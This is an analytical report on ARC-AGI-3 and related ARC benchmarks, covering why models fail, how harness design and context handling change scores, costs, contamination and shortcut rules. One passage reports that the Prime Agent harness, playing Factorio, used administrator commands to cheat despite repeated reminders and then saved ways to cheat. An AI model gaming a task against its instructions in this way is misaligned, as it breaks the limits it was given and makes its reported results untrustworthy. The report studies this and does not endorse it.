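### What went wrong for earlier models

A score of 0.2% doesn't show what a model failed to understand, so ARC Prize examined 160 recorded games and the models' explanations of their moves in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Its staff wrote the right strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

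The most common problem was that a model noticed an action's effect but not its purpose. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the pattern, and scored zero. Of the four abilities, it succeeded at exploration but failed to use what it saw to form a model of the game and a goal.

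Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about matching combinations on a key, as the ball-and-bricks game Breakout and wasted its moves on actions suited to that game. The designers had intended knowledge of the world to be no help, but in these cases it hindered the models.

Models sometimes completed a level despite misinterpreting the rules. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while treating a click as a way to teleport its character. The real rule involved pushing objects and matching shapes, but the first level could be completed without working this out. The model then failed the second level because it kept clicking on targets to "fill" them.

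Its score for that game was 2.04%. Since ka59 has seven levels, the first carries 1/28 of the weight. The score therefore implies a baseline of about 28 actions: (28/37)<sup>2</sup> / 28 = 2.04%. The model got most of the credit available for the first level without understanding it, which supports ARC Prize's decision to give early levels so little weight.

The two models also failed in different ways, which their scores of 0.18% and 0.43% don't measure. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and stick with it when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but often didn't act on it. In ka59, it correctly identified two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but never committed to a plan based on them.

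The analysis covers only public games and doesn't report how often each problem occurred. GPT-5.5 didn't show its reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that prompted it for more explanation, where it may have played differently.

It is also unclear how much of the confusion came from the models themselves. OpenAI found similar confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol's games and attributed much of it to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Without its earlier reasoning, a model might well abandon an idea it had favoured. This could explain some of GPT-5.5's indecision, but it is a less convincing explanation for Opus 4.7's habit of sticking to a wrong theory.

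### Astra's symbolic notes

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules and state of each game in a compact notation that it invented as it played. In the game s5i5, which involves arms that extend and retract, one of its plans was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The number after each verb identifies an arm by its colour, and the number after "to" is the target length. Astra also noted the coordinates of the button for each operation.

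These notes record both what an action does and how to use it to reach a particular state, the connection that Opus 4.7 missed in cd82. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize considered Astra's more precise and denser with information.

At maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra keeps its reasoning, not from the Standard run in which it scored 62.7%. The written notes may therefore not be the only reason for these results.

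The designers found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. They had expected even a model that could solve the games to need many more actions than a person. Models fail mostly because they don't understand the game.

The comparison with people favors models, however. Testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned their bonus for finishing, not for saving moves, so they had good reason to press a key just to see what happened. Astra could reason at length before each action without penalty. It needed less experience of each game than people did, but it cost much more. Its maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

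Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed the notation as support for his long-held view that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, but said the key question was how robust the ability is. ARC-AGI-3 tests this only in part, because its games are deterministic and have fixed goals. If a key rotates the container once, it will do so again in the same situation, so a single careful observation can be enough to write down a rule. Astra's method might need many more observations if the same action could have different results.

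## How the software around the model changes the score

At high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% on the 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games with one of ARC Prize's harnesses and 99.9% with the other. Each score comes from a single run, but chance can't plausibly explain a 45-point gap, so nearly all of it must be due to the harness.

### The parts of a harness

A language model keeps no memory from one request to the next. Whenever it has to choose an action, the harness sends it a block of text, sometimes with images. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the information in that block. The harness's designers decide what goes into the block and what the model may do besides choosing an action.

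The block starts with a prompt. ARC Prize's is very short, but the version in the *ARC-AGI-3* report includes an important sentence, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," which tells the model that anything it writes will still be available for its next move. A prompt can also contain far more than instructions. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes giving manuals written by GPT-5.6 to Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini scored 96.42% on the public games, but it started with knowledge that players are supposed to discover for themselves.

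The harness also has to show the model the board. A text grid gives the exact colour of all 4,096 cells, while an image may make shapes easier to recognise. Strong models seem to manage with either. Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the public games with VISTA, a harness that mainly uses images, and again with a text-only harness from NVIDIA.

A harness can also keep or discard a model's private reasoning from earlier turns. If the reasoning is discarded, the remaining history may show that the model pressed a certain key ten moves ago but not what the key press was meant to find out.

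Even a harness that keeps everything eventually runs out of room, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. There are three common ways to deal with this:

- The harness can drop the oldest messages. This is simple, but in ARC-AGI-3 the oldest messages cover the tutorial level, where the player learns the basic rules.
- It can have the model summarise the history and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. The summary may omit a detail that turns out to matter.
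- It can save the full history in a file that the model searches when necessary. Nothing is lost, but the model has to know what to look for.

Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, a team at Duke University built a harness that let a model write Python programs to extract information from its earlier moves. The model used this harness to solve all three public games then available, in about as many actions as people take.

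An agent can also write programs to plan its next actions. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with code tools on tu93, a maze game with guards. The model wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Plans that an agent tests in its own simulation don't count as actions in the game.

Finally, a harness can divide the work among several copies of a model. In Arcgentica, a harness from the company Symbolica AI, the coordinating model gives tasks to sub-agents and never plays the game itself. The sub-agents report back in short summaries, which keeps the coordinator's history short and lets it follow a long plan without filling its context window.

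### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% on the semi-private games puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's researchers reviewed records of the model's ARC-AGI-3 games and traced much of its confusion to two features of the official harness.

The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had access to its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but it had to work out the game again on each turn.

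The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit holds at most 42 boards, and an action that triggers an animation returns several boards. Some levels take people about 50 actions, so a model could lose the start of a level before finishing it.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran Sol on the 25 public games through its own developer interface, with two settings changed. The model kept its reasoning from turn to turn, and the software compacted old messages instead of dropping them. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex.

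| GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games | Score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% | about 6 times as many |
| Reasoning kept, history summarised | 38.3% | baseline |

Sol wrote less because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before every move. It also now completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

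OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but the experiment is fairly convincing. Neither setting gives the model information about ARC-AGI-3, and the model was not told how its play would be scored. The reported gain combines the two settings, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Even with its memory restored, Sol scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, so the harness doesn't fully explain its low score.

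### The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize at first defended its approach by saying that official scores use a standardised set-up, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The dispute was partly about whether this set-up was neutral, since ARC Prize may have accessed the models through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface had.

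In September, ARC Prize began reporting results from the Provider Adapter alongside those from the plain Standard harness. According to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the Provider Adapter uses the provider's own features for managing context, which can summarise long conversations and keep private reasoning. Neither harness gives the model tools like code execution by default.

The first model with published results from both was GPT-6 Astra. These are its scores on the 55 semi-private games, with the total cost of each run to the nearest $100:

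| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The effort setting changes the score by as much as 45 points with the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. A model that loses its private reasoning after every move may need to reason at length each time to work out the game again. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Across the public and semi-private games, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved with both harnesses.

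The strangest result is in the bottom row, where the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning switched off. Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve in that setting, so much of the benefit may come from how this harness handles the rest of the conversation. This is only a guess, because ARC Prize's figures don't separate the two features.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that press reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness on semi-private games, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement over two months.

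More recent models show a similar split. The next table compares four models' Standard scores, most of them reported by Faisal, with their best scores in ARC Prize's results table. Faisal attributes GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% to the Provider Adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Best official score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
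| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

The best scores are within three points of each other, so they are no longer much help in deciding which model is better. The Standard scores still range over 31 points, but they partly measure how well a model performs without its usual memory. Fable 5.2 loses 17 points under these restrictions and Argon loses 48. Fable may lose less because it writes more useful notes in its visible replies. If so, its lead is real but comes from a skill that most users will never need, because the products they use preserve the model's context.

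### The case for a bare harness

The *ARC-AGI-3* report argued in April 2026 that official scores should use the plainest possible harness, because human testers solve the games without a briefing or tools and a generally intelligent system should be able to do the same. A custom harness can contain much of its designers' thinking about the test, in which case the score partly measures their intelligence.

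To show how much the software can change a score, ARC Prize released a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of a person who had solved it. This is an extreme case of what the report calls task-specific overfitting, in which the designers knew the games in the test. In domain-specific overfitting, which is subtler, the designers may never have seen the test games but have built their system for games of that type, for example by giving it strategies that suit ARC-AGI-3 or training it on thousands of imitations.

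ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. The results varied widely between games. On a variant of tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no special harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness, but on bp35 it scored 0% either way.

ARC Prize concluded that the model could read the boards, since it scored 97.1% on tr87 with the right harness, and that seems right. It also concluded that a harness's success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, but the evidence for this is weaker. According to the report, tr87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness seems to have carried over to it. And bp35 is hard for people too, as only two of the 14 who tried it finished. Results from two games can show that a harness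 helps more on some games than on others, but not that it stops helping outside the games its designers knew.

The report also predicts that the best and most general harness ideas will end up inside the models or their providers' interfaces. This happened with chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and became part of OpenAI's o1. Compaction and retained reasoning already fit this pattern. The line between model and harness is therefore hard to draw, because a provider may run other software behind its interface and a tester using a "bare" harness could not tell.

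### General-purpose agents

The objection to custom harnesses is weaker if the harness was built for another purpose. NVIDIA (2026) developed AVO, short for Agentic Variation Operators, to write fast programs for graphics chips. In one seven-day run, it explored more than 500 ways to speed up a key operation in language models and produced versions up to 10.5% faster than a leading program. AVO keeps a lasting record of its attempts and results. It also has a supervisor that watches for repeated failures and can redirect the main agent.

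When NVIDIA connected AVO to ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the 25 public games. It took 6,624 actions, about 12% fewer than it needed in VISTA, which other researchers had made for ARC-AGI-3. NVIDIA's headline compares the 100% with a "30% model baseline", but NVIDIA warns in the article against attributing the difference to AVO. The 30% was for the semi-private games, with a different effort setting. NVIDIA also borrowed parts of its game interface from VISTA, so some of the system was designed for the benchmark.

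Prime Intellect's *Prime Agent* describes another general coding agent. The model's only tool is a Python session that stays open throughout the task. Through it, the model can search its complete history, start sub-agents and exchange messages with them, and edit its own notes and saved routines. Prime Intellect changed only the task prompt for ARC-AGI-3, and Opus 5 scored 95.0%, 95.2% and 95.5% in three runs on the public games.

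Three runs are better evidence than one, and these three scores agree closely. But Prime Intellect uses the highest score to claim that its agent beat a human baseline of 95.4%, and the middle score is just below that baseline.

A harness that learns from experience can learn to cheat. In Factorio, Prime Agent found that it could use administrator commands to put resources directly into its machines, and it did so despite regular reminders not to cheat. The process that had been saving its legitimate techniques then began saving more efficient ways to cheat.

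Other systems have reached similar scores with ordinary parts. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, reports 99.95% with Opus 5, apparently on the public games. Its harness saves each board to a text file and lets the model search the files and run scripts. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan new ones. Schema scored 98.98% on the public games using two Claude models, but this figure is flattering because the second model played any game on which the first scored below 80%, and the higher score counted.

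These results suggest that high scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't require a harness full of hints about the benchmark. Somewhere to keep the history and a way to run code seem to be enough for a strong model. However, the results all come from public games, which anyone can study, and ARC Prize says it will never put scores on those games on its official leaderboard. Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter is better evidence for the same point, because ARC Prize ran the test itself on games that aren't public.

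Scores on the public and semi-private sets also can't easily be converted into each other. The *ARC-AGI-3* report calls the public games materially easier, which fits Sol's scores of 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. But ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public set as harder.

### Notes that save moves

Most of these comparisons change many things at once. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports a somewhat better-controlled comparison, in which two harnesses used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 25 public games.

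Continual Harness has four parts that the agent can edit as it plays. The system prompt holds the agent's current strategy, a memory stores facts and possible rules, "skills" are small reusable programs, and sub-agents handle separate tasks. Each memory entry has a confidence rating, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for something the agent has confirmed repeatedly. At regular intervals, and whenever the agent completes a level or loses, a model rereads the raw record of play in a separate call and corrects all four parts. The second harness, Hermes, also has memory, skills and code execution.

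| Harness, with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the public games | Score | Levels completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual Harness | 20.54% | 64 of 183 | $774 |
| Hermes | 8.25% | 70 of 183 | $5,674 |

Hermes completed more levels than Continual Harness but earned less than half the score because it used so many actions. Karten attributes the difference largely to saved skills, which produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions. In Hermes, the model kept writing useful programs, such as route-finders, and then discarding them. Only 0.07% of its tool calls saved a skill or a memory, although there was no limit on how many it could save. Evidently, a harness has to get the model to use its memory as well as provide one.

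Part of the contrast comes from different stopping rules. Continual Harness stopped playing a game after using five times the human baseline on a level or spending $100, whereas Hermes could continue for 10,000 actions. This helps to explain why Hermes cost so much. It also makes one of Karten's comparisons less impressive. On the levels each completed, Continual Harness used 1.48 times the human baseline and Hermes used 15.30 times, but a harness that stops at five times the baseline can't average more than five. The stopping rules probably don't explain the difference in scores, though, because playing longer could only have added to Hermes's score.

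### The offline competition

The ARC-AGI-3 track of ARC Prize 2026 tests harnesses under much tighter limits. Entries run offline on hidden games, and the grand prize goes to the first eligible agent that scores 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* described the three leading entries halfway through the contest. Tufa Labs came first with The Duck, in which a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, plays by writing and running Python. The model can look at the board as an image or as text, or zoom in on part of it. When the history grows too long, The Duck drops the oldest messages, a practice OpenAI criticised in the official harness. An entry can evidently do this and still play well by the standards of that stage.

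The second entry, Reki, sent images of the board to another open model, Gemma-4-31B, and prompted it for a short plan and the next one to four actions. Reki was also built to favour small shapes in rare colours for fallback or exploratory clicks, because these tend to be buttons. This is a clear example of a harness adding human knowledge about the games.

Adding more software around the model didn't necessarily help. Tufa Labs found that its model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised. The third entry, forge, could generate several candidate actions and choose among them, but its best run had all of these features turned off.

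The final scores were far higher than expected for such small systems. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Frieder's system reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. Its agents tested ideas in short sequences of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts to files that remained available after the rest of the history was gone. The model's weights did not change in response to the test games, so it learned about each new game only through its context and these files.

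These scores are evidence against ARC Prize's view that the benefits of an engineered harness don't extend to unseen games. They don't rule out its deeper objection that an agent can be good at new ARC-AGI-3 games because its makers understood what such games are like, and still be poor at anything else. The entrants had months to design systems for this one benchmark, and Frieder also used reinforcement learning to train the weights for one submission. Testing whether these systems work more broadly would require trying them on unfamiliar tasks of another kind. NVIDIA did the reverse when it moved AVO from graphics programs to games.

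### What each score measures

The Standard harness places the same restrictions on every model, which helps in comparing models from different companies and limits how much a provider's surrounding software can contribute to the result. But the restrictions hurt a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning more than one that habitually writes everything down. A low Standard score therefore doesn't prove that a model can't learn the games, as Astra's results show.

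The Provider Adapter comes closer to measuring the product as people use it, so its score is more relevant to what Astra can do in a long conversation or a coding session. It is less suitable for comparing companies' models, because each company manages context differently and part of that process is hidden. It also leaves out much of what real products offer, including code execution and web search. ARC Prize keeps web search off because the model could leak the secret games.

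A score from a custom harness reflects both the model and the human effort that went into designing the harness. Businesses often want this combined measure because they can hire people to build a harness for their own work. The score is a lower bound on what the model can do with help, but that help may include the hardest part of the task. The more the harness's designers knew about the test, the less useful the score is for predicting how the model would handle a job that nobody has prepared it for.

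### Why cost belongs beside the score

Long reasoning, simulations and sub-agents don't lower an agent's ARC-AGI-3 score, but they make the agent more expensive to run. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* therefore plots each score against its cost, reflecting ARC Prize's view that intelligence includes solving problems with few resources.

Anyone choosing between two agents with the same score will want the cheaper one, and may well prefer a slightly worse agent at a tenth of the price. The table shows how much the cost per game varies.

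| Agent | Games | Score | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard, maximum effort | semi-private | 62.7% | $475 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter, high effort | semi-private | 99.9% | $342 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Hermes | public | 8.25% | $227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Continual Harness | public | 20.54% | $31 |
| Average human tester | public | 48% (OpenAI's estimate) | about $13, plus $5 if solved |

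By this measure, people were still much cheaper than Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize notes that most of a tester's fee pays for time and willingness to take part, and estimates that the energy a person's brain uses in a game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. Comparing that figure with Astra's price isn't fair either, because the price covers much more than electricity.

Cost figures need careful interpretation. ARC Prize uses retail prices, which a company can cut without making its model more efficient. Its policy also caps evaluations at $10,000 per run, a limit that all twelve semi-private Astra runs exceeded. Some developers give no cost. NVIDIA, for example, reports how many actions AVO took in the public games but not what the run cost, so readers can't tell whether its perfect score was expensive. No published cost includes the salaries of the people who designed the harness,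 which makes a custom system look cheaper than it was.

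## High scores without the intended ability

A model's score depends on its training as well as on its harness. The model may have seen the test's tasks in training, or practised on thousands of similar ones. It may also find the right answers using a rule that works on the test but that the designer didn't intend. In each case, a high score is weaker evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar tasks.

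### Tasks the model has seen

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Any company that collects text from the web may pick up ARC Prize's public tasks. Semi-private tasks can still leak through outside companies' interfaces, although ARC Prize requires those companies to keep no data.

The rules allow some training on ARC tasks. Chollet and colleagues describe the public training tasks as a way to learn the format and the core knowledge that the puzzles require. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI said that the preview version of o3 had trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The preview scored 76% on the semi-private tasks in its cheaper run. The released version, which OpenAI said it had not trained directly on ARC-AGI, scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. The lack of direct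 training may have contributed to the drop, but the released version was also a different model and used less computing power per task, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

ARC Prize compares public and semi-private scores to look for contamination. A gap can arise because one set is harder or because models have seen more of the other. In ARC-AGI-1, the public tasks are easier, so a model that scores 60% on them and 50% on the semi-private tasks is doing about as expected. If later models scored 80% on both, ARC Prize would suspect that the semi-private tasks had leaked. A leak wouldn't be the only explanation, because the gap also tends to narrow as both scores approach 100%.

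This method requires knowing which set is harder, and ARC Prize has given contradictory answers for ARC-AGI-3. The *ARC-AGI-3* report calls the public games easier than the hidden ones. In its current testing policy, ARC Prize calls them harder than the semi-private ones and gives no reason for the change.

The disagreement over which set of games is easier affects how to interpret several results. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones. If the public games are easier, that is enough to explain the difference. If they are harder, training on them, or on descriptions of them, may have raised Sol's score. Leaked semi-private answers would narrow the score gap expected from difficulty alone if the public games are easier, but widen it if they are harder.

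Comparisons with people have the same problem. OpenAI's estimate for the average tester appears to cover the public games, while GPT-6 Astra's official scores are for the semi-private ones. Astra's lead over people is larger than it looks if the public games are easier than the semi-private ones, and smaller if they are harder. Human results for both sets would help settle this, but ARC Prize released records for only the 25 public games.

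For now, ARC Prize accepts an outside team's ARC-AGI-3 score if the public and semi-private results are within 15 points of each other, compared with 10 points for ARC-AGI-1 and 3 for ARC-AGI-2. A good deal of contamination could go undetected within a 15-point gap.

### Knowledge of well-known games

A model that plays a famous game has probably read about it, and this can help in two ways. General advice, such as not eating rotten food in NetHack, applies every time the model plays. A walkthrough lists the specific moves that solve a fixed series of puzzles.

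BALROG generates its levels randomly, so walkthroughs don't help a model, but general advice still does. Its NetHack score therefore partly measures how well a model applies what it has read. This seems fair, since people who are good at NetHack have usually read guides too, but the score doesn't measure how well a model learns an unfamiliar game.

It is hard to say how much this knowledge raises scores. Epoch AI's expert guide to Earthborne Rangers helped models only a little, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did extremely well on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when it had manuals for them. Guides may help most when they cover the exact levels a model will play. If so, this knowledge would raise scores most on fixed games, such as the Infocom adventures in TextQuests.

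Knowledge of other games can also lower a score, as when GPT-5.5 mistook an ARC-AGI-3 game for Breakout. Researchers could measure the effect of prior knowledge by renaming a game's objects and rearranging its map without making the game harder. A model's score should stay about the same if it had worked out the puzzles, but would drop sharply if it had relied on a walkthrough.

### Practice on lookalike puzzles

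A company doesn't need the hidden ARC tasks to prepare a model for them. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes a loop that could produce millions of practice puzzles. In practice it might work like this:

1. A model invents a rule, writes it as a program and runs the program on some input grids. This gives a puzzle with a known answer.
2. The model tries to solve the puzzle from the examples alone, writing out its reasoning.
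3. Software compares the model's answer with the correct one and keeps the reasoning that succeeded.
4. The company trains the model on that reasoning, then starts again with the improved model.

If a model trains on enough puzzles, most rules in the hidden test set will resemble something it has practised. It then has much less to work out during the test, even though it has never seen the tasks.

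Chollet and colleagues believe that leading models have overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in roughly this way, by accident or on purpose. Their main evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models each grid as a table of digits, and its prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning matched 3 and 6 to the same colours that ARC's own software uses: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

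The model is unlikely to have guessed ARC's colour code, so it almost certainly learned it in training. But it could have learned the code from ordinary web text, because the puzzles have been public since 2019 and many papers and websites discuss them. The remark is therefore good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC material, but weak evidence that Google ran a loop like the one above. It also doesn't show how much the exposure helped. Chollet and colleagues concede that they can't measure the overfitting's effect on scores or tell whether it was deliberate.

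In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure something similar by replacing the ten digits in the public ARC-AGI evaluation tasks with symbols such as "!" and "&", which doesn't change the logic of any puzzle. GPT-5.2's average over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

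The researchers attribute the drop to training on ARC tasks in their usual form. But training data contains many other tables of numbers and few tables of punctuation marks, so the drop might have occurred without any ARC training. Shuffling the digits within each puzzle would be a better test, because the grids would still consist of numbers but no longer match ARC's colour code. GPT-5.2 kept most of its score, so familiarity with the digits can't account for all of its ability.

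Useful lookalikes are harder to make than the loop suggests. Some of the puzzles that Nguyen and Trinh generated include a key that gives colours a meaning, as some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles do. But their key always assigns the same six roles in the same kind of strip at the edge of the grid, so a model can learn a single way to read it, whereas every key in ARC-AGI-2 takes a new form. This may be another reason training on their puzzles didn't help. A large company could presumably build a more varied generator, but generating many puzzles doesn't by itself guarantee good coverage.

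There is also a good case that this kind of practice is legitimate. People get better at puzzles by doing many of them, and a model that solves a puzzle it has never seen has learned more than a list of answers. Chollet and colleagues themselves say that the new kind of overfitting reflects real progress, because older models couldn't adapt to even moderately unfamiliar tasks.

An experiment by Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, partly supports this view. They generated 1,600 new grid puzzles and trained a small network on them from scratch. With three examples of each puzzle, the network solved 18% of new test inputs. With 24 examples, it solved 77%, more than any of the eight much larger language models they tested solved with three. The extra examples evidently taught the network rules that worked on new grids. But ARC is meant to test whether a solver can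 find a rule from about three examples, and a network that needs 24 lacks the efficiency that Chollet wanted to measure.

Practice therefore matters much less when people use the score to predict how a model will do on more grid puzzles than when they use it to predict how the model will do on tasks for which nobody has generated practice material.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and her colleagues have studied whether models solve grid puzzles by using the intended ideas. (Mitchell also sits on the academic panel that reviews ARC Prize's methods.) *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced the group's own puzzles, which are built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "above and below". Each concept has ten tasks with three test inputs each, or 480 inputs in total. The tasks are meant to be easy for people. They present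 each concept in many settings, so a solver that knows only one version of "inside" should fail on others.

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) found that GPT-4 scored far below people, and that GPT-4V, the version that could process images, was even further behind. By 2025, o3 scored 77% on the text version of the tasks at medium effort, slightly above the 73% people had scored with pictures.

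To find out whether the newer models had used the intended concepts, Beger and colleagues asked three of them to write down the rule along with the output grid. They judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, fitted the examples through some other pattern, or didn't fit the examples at all. They used the same categories to judge rules that people had written for the same puzzles.

In one task, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to take the colours that appeared least often, sort them by their code numbers and pick the second smallest. Both rules give 4 on a row coded 2, 4, 7, but on 4, 2, 7 the intended rule gives 2 and Claude's gives 4. Claude's rule fitted the examples and produced the right answer on the test, but it depended on code numbers that were meant to be arbitrary.

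The table shows the results for models at medium effort with access to Python. People saw only the picture version.

| Solver | Correct grids, text | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, images | Intended rule stated, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 28% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
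| People | not tested | 7% (images) | 73% | not comparable |

When the puzzles were given as text, more than a quarter of o3's correct answers came with a rule that missed the intended concept, so accuracy overstated how often o3 had grasped it. With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so accuracy understated their grasp of the concepts. They often misread the image, sometimes getting even the size of the grid wrong.

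People also used unintended or wrong rules, possibly for more than the 7% of correct answers shown in the table. For another 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or unclear, so the researchers couldn't classify it. Leaving those answers out raises the human figure from 7% to 9%. If all of their rules were unintended or wrong, the figure would be 26%, nearly the same as o3's. That extreme is unlikely, but the unclassified rules make the gap between people and models less certain.

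The comparison is also uneven because people saw colours while models saw digits, so only the models could use the fact that one colour has a higher code number than another. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts with digits. They reply that others had treated high scores on the text version as evidence of humanlike reasoning, an inference they dispute. The reply is fair, but it doesn't settle whether models are more prone to shortcuts than people would be under the same conditions.

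A model's stated rule may also differ from the one it used. In the text version, the rule matched the model's own output grid in 92% to 98% of cases. This makes careless descriptions unlikely, but a model could still have found the answer in one way and explained it in another. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 test inputs, only about 55% of the inputs got the same type of rule every time, though the overall rates were much more stable.

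### Follow-ups on newer models

Judging written rules by hand is slow and partly subjective. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) instead uses five tests that software can score. After studying a puzzle's examples, a model must write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, make up a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

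On 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct output grid 84% to 89% of the time, but passed all five tests on only 38% to 58%. The extra tests also reversed the ranking of two other models. MiniMax M2.5 beat Kimi K2.5 on output grids, 73% to 63%, but passed all five tests on 21% of tasks, compared with Kimi's 39%. On 50 new handmade puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

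Much of this drop would occur with any set of five tests. A model with an 85% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests would pass all five only 44% of the time. To account for this, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had already passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tests, and in 20.2% when given one kind of test five times. Most of the failures in this small sample therefore seem to reflect general unreliability, and only about five percentage points come from testing the rule in different ways. The study has no human scores on the five tests, so it is unclear how many people would pass them all.

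The models' inconsistency is stronger evidence. When a model wrote a correct program for an ARC-AGI-1 task but failed one of the other tests, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time. The models had usually stated the right rule in one test and failed to follow it in another, instead of misunderstanding the rule and consistently applying their version of it.

Mondorf and colleagues looked for the same weakness by giving each of their 1,600 puzzles ten test inputs. The best of their eight language models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one input for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. With only one or two inputs per puzzle, it would have received credit for many puzzles that it couldn't solve reliably. But not all of these failures mean that the model misunderstood the rule. A model that knew every rule but made a mistake on one grid in 20 would get all ten right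 only 60% of the time.

The eight models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on the new puzzles. Contamination could explain part of that difference, but the new puzzles may also be harder. The new counting puzzles, for example, require coloured stripes drawn over the input grid, while the old ones usually require separate bars.

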